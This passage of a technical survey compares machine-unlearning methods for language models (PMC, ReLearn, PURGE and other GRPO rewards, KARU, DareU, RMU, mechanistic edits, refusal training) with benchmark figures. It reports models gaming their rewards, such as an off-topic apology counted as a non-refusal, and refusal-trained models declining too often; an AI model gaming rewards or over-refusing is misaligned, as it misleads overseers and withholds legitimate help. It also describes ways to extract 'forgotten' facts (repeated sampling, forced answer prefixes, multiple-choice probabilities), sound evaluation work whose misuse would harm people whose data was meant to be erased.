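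The theorem rules out the sampling errors that cause ordinary model collapse, so the convergence comes from selection. In practice, sampling errors matter a great deal. Phi-1.5, a small model, needed at least ten samples per question to reach the highest reward, and even then only reached it on the eighth pass over the data. With fewer samples, it converged on answers with lower rewards because it never sampled better ones.

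A model can also earn the highest reward without forgetting. The original model's greedy answer about Velt is "Portuguese". "The language of Camões" shares no words with that answer, so it would earn the full reward despite leaking the fact. If the original greedy answer is wrong, PMC would steer the model away from it, possibly towards the true answer.

PMC never trains on the reference answer, which Scholten and colleagues present as a privacy advantage. But its reward uses the model's own greedy answer, y, which is nearly a copy of the text to be forgotten. In their Llama 3.2 3B model, greedy answers to the forget-set questions had a ROUGE-L score of 0.95 against the reference answers. The advantage is more practical, since a company can use PMC when it no longer has the original data.

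On TOFU, PMC balanced forgetting and utility better than six other methods in Phi-1.5 and Llama, each with 100 combinations of settings. It also did better than four methods in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After unlearning, the models gave invented facts, gibberish or refusals such as "There is no public information". The Llama model usually produced only the end marker. An empty answer gets the full reward because it shares no words with the original one.

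Scholten and colleagues then sampled 100 answers per question from the Llama model and recorded the highest ROUGE-L score. For almost all the forgotten questions, PMC's answers shared no words with the reference answers, while NPO, SimNPO and DPO leaked considerably. Training and testing used the same temperature (0.9) and top-p (0.95). The broader test in *Leak@k* used a smaller Llama model with both set to 1, and PMC leaked answers to about 15% of the questions within 128 attempts. That was much better than NPO, but the retain score fell by over a third, from 0.369 to 0.235. General ability held up better in Scholten and colleagues' tests, where Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.604 to 0.592.

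Making other answers more likely may also leave fewer signs of tampering. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions and checked which option the unlearned Phi-1.5 models gave the lowest probability. When NPO's model gave one option a very low probability, that option was often the right answer, even though the researchers had reworded it. An attacker could therefore recover the fact by picking that option. Scholten and colleagues found no such pattern with PMC. RULE trains directly against correct answers and has unusually low leak scores, so it could have the same weakness as NPO.

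NPO also affected text unrelated to the forgotten authors. In Wikipedia passages, it lowered the probability of tokens that also occur in the forget set by 0.12 on average, relative to a model trained only on the retain set. With PMC, the average change was about zero. A model made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to predict the word "carpenter" in an article about furniture.

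### Supplying a replacement

PMC depends on a suitable answer appearing in its samples. ReLearn, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed alongside their work on the probability seesaw, uses another language model to write one. The replacement answers stay on topic but leave out the private details, and ReLearn trains on them with the ordinary loss. It also rewords the questions so that training covers several prompts for each fact.

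Both methods benefit from the softmax gradient. If each answer's logit can change independently, a training step towards a replacement with probability p raises its logit by η × (1 − p) and lowers every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. This lowers the logits of all the fact's wordings, including those that nobody has listed or sampled, and the most likely wordings fall fastest. Gradient ascent on one wording lowers that wording's logit but raises the logits of all other answers, including the fact's other wordings, in proportion to their probabilities.

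A model trained on replacement answers can learn to begin with them but still produce the old continuations after other openings. Scholten and colleagues tested this with a model trained to reply "I don't know" to the forget-set questions. It leaked little when they sampled its answers, but it revealed much of the forgotten material when they made each answer begin with "The answer is:". PMC's model withstood this attack. ReLearn's replacements are more varied than a fixed refusal, so they should cover more openings, but only those that occur in the training answers.

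### Reducing the variety of answers

Another way to deal with leaks in repeated samples is to make the samples more alike. NPO+ENT comes from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, which also introduced the upper limits on the chance of a leak. It adds the average entropy of the next-token predictions to an NPO loss:

L = NPO loss + ordinary loss on the retain set + λ × (1/m) × Σ H(predictions at position i), over the m tokens of an answer

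The entropy H is low when one token has most of the probability, so training to lower H makes each prediction more concentrated. If H fell to zero, every sample would be the greedy answer, and asking 128 times would reveal no more than asking once.

Lowering the entropy helps only if the greedy answer is safe. If the reference answer has become less likely and "She writes in Portuguese" is now the most likely output, lowering the entropy makes this leak more likely. It can also make unlikely leaks rarer, but the entropy term doesn't distinguish between true and false answers.

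In the *Leak@k* experiment, NPO+ENT leaked slightly more than NPO at every k, ending at 0.764 compared with 0.745. It had also forgotten less before repeated sampling, with 25.2% of its greedy answers leaking, against 19.0% for NPO. If NPO+ENT had made the answers much more alike, its leakage should have grown more slowly with k, but it grew at nearly the same rate as NPO's. The researchers trained NPO+ENT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate they used for RULE on TOFU. A stronger setting might have had more effect, but it would also have reduced the variety of harmless answers.

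### What the samples miss

A filter can catch a wording only after the model has generated it. Over its three rounds, RULE draws 60 answers to each TOFU question. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a particular leak, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 contains it, yet a user who asks 128 times has a 72% chance of seeing it. At 0.1% per answer, RULE would miss the leak 94% of the time. RULE's low score at k = 128 therefore suggests that training against the leaks it found also suppressed many it hadn't found, at least for the same questions.

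Sampling at a higher temperature produces rare answers more often. Scholten and colleagues found that this strengthened forgetting with PMC in Phi-1.5, but that temperatures above 1.5 reduced the model's utility. However, PMC needs rare answers that are harmless, whereas RULE needs rare leaks and would have to separate them from more nonsense at high temperatures.

Leaks that the filter doesn't recognise are a more serious problem, because training can make them more likely. Suppose a classifier accepts every wording that contains "Portuguese" as a leak but misses "The language of Camões", which has a probability of 0.02. Wrong answers have a total of 0.20. If training removes all the leaks the classifier finds and the rest keep their proportions, the missed leak rises to

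0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.09

The model now states the fact in one answer out of eleven, while a test with the same classifier detects no leaks. PMC's word-overlap reward leads to the same figure, since both "The language of Camões" and "Spanish" get the full reward. Training with one judge and testing with another would at least reveal this failure, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

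Finally, samples cover only a model's answers to the prompts an engineer thought to use. Suppression does spread to other prompts to some extent. After PMC, the Llama model that gave empty answers to the forget-set questions also gave them to TOFU's paraphrased versions. But unlearning in English often leaves facts accessible in other languages and formats, and none of the experiments with RULE, PMC or the two BS methods sampled answers in a second language. Sampling across languages and formats would also take much more computation. RULE generated 24,000 answers to the 400 forget-set questions, and ten rewordings of each question in each of five languages would raise that to 1.2 million at the same rate.

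## Can whole answers be penalised by reinforcement learning?

The sampling methods above turn a model's answers into training text. Reinforcement learning instead scores each answer with a reward function, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This suits the problem because the score applies to the whole answer. An engineer doesn't need to anticipate the wording "The language of Camões" as long as they can recognise that it reveals Mara Velt's language.

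### The reward objective

Training tries to maximise the expected reward over the model's own answers to a prompt x:

J = Σ P(y | x) × r(x, y), over all answers y

Suppose a perfect leak detector assigns a reward of 0 to every answer that states the fact and 1 to every other answer. The expected reward J is then the total probability of the answers that don't state the fact, so J = 1 − F, where F is the total probability of the answers that do. Any step that raises J lowers F by the same amount.

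Nobody can calculate the sum, but sampled answers are enough to estimate which way to change the weights. If each answer has its own logit, a step changes the logit of an answer with probability p by, on average,

η × p × (r − J)

At F = 0.80, the logit of "She writes in Portuguese" falls by 0.03η and that of "Spanish" rises by about 0.10η. Gradient ascent on sampled leaks alone, the idea behind RULE, moves the logits in the same direction, and the reward version multiplies each change by F. This is also true with shared weights, because the gradient of F is F times the average gradient of log P over the leaking answers. With a yes-or-no detector, then, the reward only rescales the update, by a factor that shrinks as leaks become rare. A reward's advantage is that it can also favour some harmless answers over others.

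### Comparing answers in groups

Most of the work on unlearning with rewards uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here is a group of four answers about Velt:

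| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Portuguese" | 0 | −0.58 |
| "She writes in Portuguese" | 0 | −0.58 |
| "The language of Camões" | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Spanish" | 1 | +1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then raises the probability of each token in "Spanish" and lowers that of each token in the other three answers. Two safeguards limit these changes. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, before the model draws new samples. A penalty with weight β increases as the model's predictions move away from those of a reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

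If all four answers leak, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. At F = 0.80, this happens to 41% of groups of four. The same problem occurs at the end of training, when nearly every answer is harmless. If 1% of answers leak, 92% of groups of eight contain no leak. Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for this. A single leak in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, so the rare leaks that are sampled are strongly penalised.

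### PURGE and its word list

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, replace the perfect detector with a list of words. Their method, PURGE, works on one famous person from RWKU at a time:

1. Ask the model questions about the person.
2. Have GPT-4 extract names and phrases that describe the person from the answers, check them by hand, and keep the 50 most descriptive.
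3. Sample a group of answers to each question. An answer earns 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model with GRPO, and repeat.

They offer two guarantees. The first says that the probability of producing a listed word shrinks by at least a fixed fraction with every update:

p after T updates ≤ (1 − ηε)^T × p at the start

where η is the step size and ε the clipping limit. The proof assumes that each update cuts the probability of every forbidden answer by at least that fraction. GRPO doesn't ensure this. Clipping limits how far an update can go, not how little it can do, and a group whose answers all contain listed words causes no reduction at all. Zaradoukas and colleagues explain their experiments with a weaker version, which promises only that listed words end up no more likely than in the original model.

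The second guarantee is that any measure of usefulness between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(KL/2). The paper estimates the KL divergence at about 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.16. The inequality is standard, but the divergence must be measured over whole answers to the questions the model should still handle. The 0.05 appears to be a per-token figure from training on questions about the person to be forgotten, so the true limit could be much looser.

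The main test used Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Lower scores in the first three columns mean more forgetting, and higher scores in the last column mean better retention.

| Model | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Questions on related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
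| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

PURGE removed much less of the target knowledge than NPO, but it also did less damage to related knowledge. Its forget set had up to 46 times fewer tokens than a competing method's, although that count excludes the answers the model generates during training. On TOFU, PURGE barely changed the model, raising forget quality from about 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹⁹, when 0.05 is a pass. Every other method in that comparison also failed.

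A word list also brings back the problem of rewordings. If the list contains "Portuguese" but not "Camões", then "The language of Camões" earns the full reward, the same as "Spanish". The KL penalty shows where this leads. Without the group scaling, the distribution with the best balance of reward and divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β)

With β = 0.04, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion, relative to one with a reward of 0. Answers with listed wordings almost disappear. The other answers keep their relative probabilities, including the unlisted leak, which ends up at 0.09, as it did with the faulty classifier in the RULE example. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't capture paraphrases beyond the extracted phrases. They argue that penalising whole answers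 also suppresses the contexts in which the listed words occur, and PURGE did lower scores on eight of nine types of adversarial prompt. This is some evidence that the suppression spreads beyond the listed words, but the adversarial score is still 80% of its original value.

### Partial credit

A yes-or-no reward is the same for an answer with one forbidden phrase as for an answer with ten. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), tests two graded rewards with the same kind of list. One is an exponential reward, e^(−m/τ), where m is the number of times listed phrases occur and τ sets how quickly the reward falls. The other subtracts a weight for each listed phrase that appears. The weights come from applying PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to a network of phrases linked by similarity of meaning. For Stephen King,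 his name and book titles such as *The Shining* get the highest weights.

Graded rewards let a model learn from groups in which every answer leaks. Suppose four answers contain one, two, three and three listed phrases. A binary reward gives all four 0, so no answer has an advantage over the others. With τ = 0.5, the exponential reward gives 0.135, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.002, and after scaling, the first answer has an advantage of about +1.7. The model moves towards naming fewer listed phrases, although this update makes an answer that still leaks more likely.

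The gain was mostly in speed. The best PageRank version improved the forgetting scores by 37% within 500 steps, a level the binary reward took 1,500 steps to reach. After 1,500 steps, the scores for 20 people were as follows (lower is better):

| Reward | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
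| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank, best version | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

According to the abstract, both graded rewards consistently outperform the binary one, but the exponential reward did slightly worse than the binary one on all three measures. The differences are also small compared with the variation between people (standard deviation 0.14 to 0.22). Finer grading doesn't help with wordings missing from the list, which earn full marks under all three rewards.

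### Forgetting, refusing or changing the subject

A reward for leaving things out doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, compared four rewards with otherwise identical GRPO training, on ten people from RWKU and Qwen2.5 models of four sizes:

- a word list, taken from PURGE;
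- the same list with extra reward for answers that a classifier doesn't recognise as refusals;
- a judge that gives full marks for useful information on the broader topic with no specifics about the person;
- a refusal reward, included for contrast.

They then asked each model 60 new questions per person and had a different judge label the greedy answers. The table shows the median person for the three-billion-parameter model. An answer can have several labels, and "refuses or avoids" includes changing the subject.

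| Reward | Drop in RWKU forget score | Reveals specific information | Useful on the broader topic | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.316 | 32.5% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Word list, refusals discouraged | 0.217 | 45.0% | 95.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge | 0.218 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | 0.261 | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |

The model trained with the word list scores best on RWKU, yet it revealed specific information in about a third of its answers. The models trained with the judge's reward and with the word list that discouraged refusals score equally well on RWKU, but the first leaked almost nothing and the second leaked in 45% of its answers. RWKU compares wording with a reference answer, so a refusal, a change of subject and a rewording can all count as forgetting.

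The effect of training against the word list varied with model size. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, refused or avoided 98% of the questions. The largest, with seven billion, refused or avoided only 18%, and half of its answers revealed specific information, although only 35% named the person. This is the clearest evidence that a model trained against a word list can still reveal the facts in other words.

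Training also produced answers that satisfied the other rewards without doing what the researchers wanted. One model, penalised for refusing, answered a question about Karl Marx with an apology and several sentences about internet regulations, which the classifier didn't count as a refusal. The classifier did count "This method is transformative" as a refusal when a model rewarded for refusing gave that answer to a question about Marlon Brando's acting.

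Training often failed to start because the original models revealed specific information in nearly every answer, so most groups had identical rewards. Without preparation, only one run with the three-billion-parameter model learned anything, and none with the seven-billion-parameter model did. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 in trial runs with the word list didn't solve this. If 99.9% of answers leak, 97% of groups of 32 still contain only leaks. Balbastre and colleagues therefore first trained the models briefly on answers about neighbouring topics, after which all four rewards worked at every model size. This preparation favours the judge's reward, because it teaches the kind of answer the judge scores highly. The tests used greedy decoding, so they don't measure how often the judge-trained models would leak under sampling.

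### Rewarding refusals on purpose

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to refuse. This method, Reinforcement UnLEarning, shares only its acronym with the RULE in the previous section, which looks for leaks to suppress. For a question about Stephen King, an answer earns half the reward for matching a refusal template and half for mentioning King's name. PURGE would penalise a refusal that mentions King, because his name is on its list.

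To stop the model refusing everything, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write copies of the questions that replaced King's name with another, such as J.K. Rowling. On these boundary questions, half the reward is for not refusing and half is for resembling the original model's answer. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a few example refusals so that some of its sampled answers would be refusals.

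They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with RWKU, using scores from 0 to 100:

| Model | Forget set (lower is better) | Related subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| Refusal examples only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Reinforcement UnLEarning with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| Without the refusal examples | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Without the boundary questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

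The two ablations in the last rows show why the method needs both additions. The model hardly changed when it had no refusals to sample, and it lost most of what it should have kept when there were no genuine boundary questions.

Rewarding one kind of replacement, here a refusal, protects against unlisted wordings better than rewarding the absence of certain words. "The language of Camões" isn't a refusal, so it would earn less reward, as would "Portuguese". But the reward doesn't directly penalise leaks. A reply that declines to discuss King, then names him and gives the title of his first novel, could earn the full reward. The method also aims only to suppress outputs, and a model that refuses exactly the questions about one person makes it obvious who asked to be forgotten.

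### Which tokens deserve the blame?

A whole-answer reward applies to every token in the answer. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the tokens in the title carry the fact. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that fact-carrying tokens make up 9.3% of Llama's answers to RWKU's forget-set questions, and 4.4% after training on refusals. They argue that a single reward spreads the training signal over words unrelated to the fact.

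Spreading the penalty over a whole answer would matter less with enough samples. "She writes in" also begins "She writes in Spanish", so training pushes the shared words down in some answers and up in others, while it only ever pushes "Portuguese" down. But the average over a group of eight answers is very noisy. Measurements by Xu and colleagues fit this account. After Reinforcement UnLEarning, predictions had moved about three times as far from the original model's at the fact-carrying tokens as elsewhere (a KL divergence of 0.770 compared with 0.246). A whole-answer reward therefore does concentrate changes on the right tokens, though less sharply than it might.

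Their method, KARU, starts from the same refusal-trained model and makes three changes:

- Each token gets its own reward. On forget-set questions, a token that carries the fact earns −1, a token in a refusal earns +1 and any other token earns 0. On retain-set questions the signs are reversed.
- A second loss raises the entropy of the predictions at the fact-carrying tokens, so that the probability doesn't simply move to one close alternative.
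- Training draws more often on retain-set questions that produce internal activity similar to the forget set's, since those suffer most from unlearning.

Xu and colleagues added these one at a time to their own runs of Reinforcement UnLEarning with GRPO:

| Version | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Forget score overall | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer reward | 23.7 | 41.1 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
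| Token rewards | 17.6 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| Plus higher entropy | 14.0 | 31.5 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| Plus weighted retain set | 11.2 | 34.0 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Token rewards account for most of the improvement, and the full method forgets more while losing almost no additional related knowledge. The benefit is less certain for unusual prompts. PPO is an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. With PPO, token rewards improved the overall forget score from 30.3 to 27.7 but worsened the score on adversarial prompts from 34.2 to 39.0.

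Greater precision also requires someone to specify which tokens carry the fact. KARU does this with a program that recognises names in the forget-set questions and answers, so it again depends on a word list. A leak that isn't on the list earns a reward of 0, which is higher than the reward for a listed leak but lower than the reward for a refusal. Training also mainly affects the first token of each phrase that carries the fact and leaves the later tokens largely unchanged, so a user who supplies the first token may still get the rest.

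### Scoring where an answer came from

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, train a small language model to classify which data owner's text an answer most resembles. Their method, DareU, then uses PPO to reward answers that the classifier doesn't attribute to the owner who asked for deletion. This avoids both word lists and refusals. To find which parts of an answer lead to the attribution, DareU scores the text so far at regular intervals instead of waiting for the end.

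One TOFU question is about which of an author's books most clearly shows the influence of a radiologist father. The original model's correct answer had an attribution score of 0.9998. The retrained model invented a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and scored 0.006, while a broken model that repeated the word "keen" scored 0.28. A lower score means a higher reward, so reinforcement learning rewards the plausible wrong answer more than the gibberish, whereas gradient ascent would favour the gibberish.

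With Llama 2 7B and 20 authors to forget, DareU scored 0.407 ROUGE-L on the forget set, close to the retrained model's 0.381 and far from the original model's 0.908. On the retain set it scored 0.797, compared with 0.917 for the retrained model. Unlearning took about eight minutes, compared with 20 for retraining and half a minute for gradient ascent. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, suggests much less forgetting, as it rose from 0.508 to 0.564, about a third of the way to the retrained model's 0.669. The model had largely stopped writing the stored answers but still gave true answers a higher probability than false ones.

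The classifier may explain part of that gap. It picked the right owner 88% of the time, but it learned to recognise the owner's text, which includes names, style and typical phrases as well as facts. The one-word answer "Portuguese" could have come from anyone's data, so it might get a high reward even though it states the fact the owner wanted forgotten.

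## Can a method act on the fact instead of its wordings?

Methods that train on a model's answers often miss questions and answers they didn't train on. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claims. This may be because the training acts on the model's output. If "Portuguese", "Portugiesisch" and "The language of Camões" all draw on one record inside the model, changing that record would affect every wording at once, so an engineer wouldn't need to list them.

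### Does a model store a fact only once?

A language model passes text through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The final hidden state of the token just before the answer determines the probabilities of the answer's first token.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests whether a model can hold a fact that it fails to produce. The experiment used Pythia-410M, a small model, and the capitals of invented countries. One copy of the model was first trained on 1,000 practice facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". Another was trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a command. Both copies were then trained on 1,000 new facts written only as statements. The table shows how often each copy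 gave the right capital for the new facts.

| Prompt | Practised with statements only | Practised with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |

Neither copy was trained on the last five prompts. Both produced the new facts equally well when the prompt matched the training sentence, but the first copy could hardly produce them after a colon. It still scored zero on the fourth prompt after four times as much training on the new facts.

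The first copy had nevertheless stored the facts. When Jang and colleagues shifted the hidden state just before the answer in one direction, the score on the fourth prompt rose from 0.000 to 0.921. The direction was the same for every country, so it could not have supplied the capitals. A direction derived from birth years instead of capitals worked almost as well, at 0.910.

Several prompts can therefore draw on one stored fact, as the proposal requires. But an unlearning method could stop some prompts from retrieving the fact without removing it, and a test that used only those prompts would not show that the fact was still stored. These facts were also unusually simple, since the model learned each from a single sentence. A model trained on thousands of documents about a famous person may store a fact about that person in more than one place.

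### Redirecting hidden states

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, trains a model's hidden states instead of its answers. Its loss is

L = average of ‖h(t) − c × u‖² over forget-set tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

Here h(t) is the hidden state of token t after one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the same state in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far the hidden states should move along it. The first term pushes the hidden states of all forget-set tokens towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps the hidden states of other text where they were.

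The loss doesn't refer to any answer. If its first term fell to zero for every forgotten question, the later layers would receive the same input for all of them and give them all the same next-token probabilities, so no wording of any answer would have an advantage. However, the loss doesn't require any change to the stored facts, so Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression.

*Leak@k* tested how well this works under sampling, using WMDP's biology questions and a judge that graded the free-text answers. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, the RMU model leaked almost nothing. With both at 1, leakage rose clearly as the number of samples grew. Either the first term of the loss had not made the model's answers independent of the question, or the leaks were lucky guesses. Distinguishing these explanations would require a retrained model, which WMDP doesn't have.

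In another test, the multiple-choice questions had a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model selected it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and an NPO model 94.2%. The RMU model therefore selected one of the other four options in more than a third of cases, though these figures don't show how often those answers were correct.

RMU did much worse on TOFU. With greedy decoding, the original model leaked on 34.3% of the forget-set questions, the RMU model on 31.5% and the retrained model on 8.3%, so RMU closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original and retrained models. A likely reason is that RMU has to move the hidden states of forgotten text without moving those of other text. Text about dangerous biology differs from ordinary text in many ways, but TOFU's forgotten authors differ from its retained authors mainly in names and details. RMU's settings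 may also have been too weak.

RMU thus makes forgetting depend less on how the answer is worded, but only for prompts whose hidden states it redirects. Its weak transfer across languages, reported earlier, is consistent with this.

### Editing the place where the model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tried to change the stored fact itself. They relied on earlier research that divides the recall of a fact into two stages, fact lookup and extraction. During lookup, certain layers first add information about a subject to its hidden state. During extraction, other parts of the model then move the relevant detail to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. For a question about Mara Velt, lookup would add her language to the hidden state at "Velt", and extraction would turn it into "Portuguese", or into "B" if Portuguese were option B.

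Engineers usually look for the important components by changing one component at a time and measuring the effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues call this output tracing and argue that it mostly finds extraction components. Editing those components might stop the model from writing "Portuguese" but leave it able to choose "B".

To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the hidden states after each layer. The layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply were the ones adding the information. They then updated only those layers, training the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes, together with ordinary training on the other athletes and on general text. For comparison, they made the same edits in components found by output tracing and in the whole model.

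Training used one sentence form, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", while the main test used multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to the new format much better than other edits did, and the models chose the new answer over 40% more often than after any other kind of edit. These results are averages over three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited through output tracing regained up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Probes on the early layers of models edited through output tracing could still identify the true sport of nearly every edited athlete, even though the models no longer gave it as an answer. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of the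 true sport.

This is the most direct evidence that a method can act on a fact across several formats, but it has gaps. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, the choice of components made little difference. On CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, lookup edits again carried over best to multiple choice. The relearning test did not distinguish the methods there, because none of the edited models regained much. Guo and colleagues also had to identify the lookup components by hand and needed a different procedure for each dataset. Neither of the main tests used other languages or repeated sampling.

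Most of these experiments also replaced a true answer with a false one. This is easier to measure than forgetting, but it is often not what people want. A person who asks a company to erase a medical record is unlikely to be satisfied if the model names a different illness instead.

Facts might be easier to locate if the model had a separate memory for them. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested models built this way. They recalled 99.8% of simple facts with the memory switched on and 33% with it switched off. Unless that 33% came from guessing, the models could still have recalled some facts after the whole memory was deleted. The models also lost the ability to recall a fact and the ability to combine it with another at different levels of damage. A model that no longer answers a direct question about a fact might therefore still use that fact to answer a two-step question.

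### Recognising the topic and declining

A method can also leave the model's knowledge mostly alone and train it to recognise questions about the forgotten topic. Liao and colleagues call their version targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU). It has two steps:

1. For each forget-set example, another language model from DeepSeek writes a passage of reasoning about why the request falls within the forbidden topic, followed by a polite refusal that offers a harmless alternative.
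2. The model trains on the reasoning and the refusal, and at the same time on the gradient-difference loss, which makes the original text less likely.

For a question x with reasoning r and refusal s, the loss is

L = −log P(r | x) − log P(s | x, r) + α × gradient-difference loss

with α normally 0.1. The reasoning is supposed to help the model generalise, because it describes the topic instead of one particular wording.

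A judge rated the models' answers from 0 to 10. The unlearning rating in the table averages scores for how relevant, clear and helpful the refusals were. The retention rating averages scores for readability, specificity and logic on general-knowledge questions. These results are for WMDP's biology questions.

| Model | Unlearning rating | Retention rating | Specificity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
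| RMU | 1.93 | 6.48 | 6.42 |
| TRU | 7.01 | 4.19 | 2.56 |
| TRU without reasoning | 9.00 | 2.87 | 0.15 |
| TRU without gradient difference | 3.04 | 2.99 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the reasoning, the model refused almost everything, including general-knowledge questions, so the reasoning helps it tell topics apart. The retention ratings warrant caution. TRU's average matches the original model's only because a rise in readability offset a drop of about a quarter in specificity. The judge also rated RMU far above the model it was made from, which suggests that the ratings depend heavily on style.

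TRU's refusals generalized well to new wordings. Translating the WMDP questions lowered the unlearning rating by only 0.24 in Spanish and 0.47 in Russian. Two prompts designed to get around refusals lowered it by 0.33 and 0.65. After brief retraining on 5 or 15 forget-set examples, the rating was still about 6.6.

All these figures measure whether the model still refuses to answer, which doesn't show whether it retains the fact. Gradient difference alone scored zero because its output was gibberish, even though gibberish doesn't reveal the fact. On TOFU, Liao and colleagues took the unlearning rating from questions about real authors, which the benchmark includes to check that a model keeps its other knowledge, so TRU's high scores there suggest that it refuses too often.

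The difference between declining and not knowing also affects the probability of a leak. Suppose a model declines a question with probability d and otherwise answers as before, stating the fact with probability F₁. If the refusals themselves reveal nothing,

P(fact | prompt) = (1 − d) × F₁

With d = 0.99 and F₁ = 0.80, the fact probability for Velt's language is 0.008. Every wording of the answer becomes less likely by the same factor, including wordings nobody had to list, such as "The language of Camões". But someone who asks 128 times still has a 64% chance of getting the answer at least once, and a prompt that lowers d to 0.5 raises the fact probability to 0.40. Gradient difference also lowers F₁, but mainly for the wordings in the forget set.

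A model that declines to answer, like an output filter, has to recognise what it must avoid. In one published example, a user asks how to identify a bacterium contaminating a cell culture. In its reasoning, the model mentions that a paper describes the bacterium's toxins and concludes that it should avoid the subject. Anyone who can read the reasoning learns something that the final refusal leaves out.

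### Never learning the fact

If developers filter a fact out of the training data, the model doesn't learn wordings that later need to be suppressed, though it may still guess or infer the fact. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

Filtering requires the developer to find the fact's many wordings in the training documents instead of suppressing them in the model's answers. Missing even a few documents could matter. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the copy previously trained with five forms was given each new fact only as a statement, yet produced it 97.7% of the time when the prompt looked like a list entry. One sentence form left in the training data can therefore make a fact available through other forms of question. Filtering also can't fulfill a request made after training unless the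 developer trains the model again.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a less compute-intensive way to produce a model that never learned the unwanted material. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. They first used distillation to test whether matching a clean model's output is enough to achieve this.

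The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the ability to forget. They trained a second model of the same design, the teacher, only on English. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and one starting from random weights, to match the teacher's output. Both matched it almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean text, the student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the teacher. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the abilities to forget, gave the same result.

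This is a serious problem for every method that judges success by outputs. Even if an engineer could match the retrained model's probabilities on every tested answer, the edited model might still contain what it was supposed to forget.

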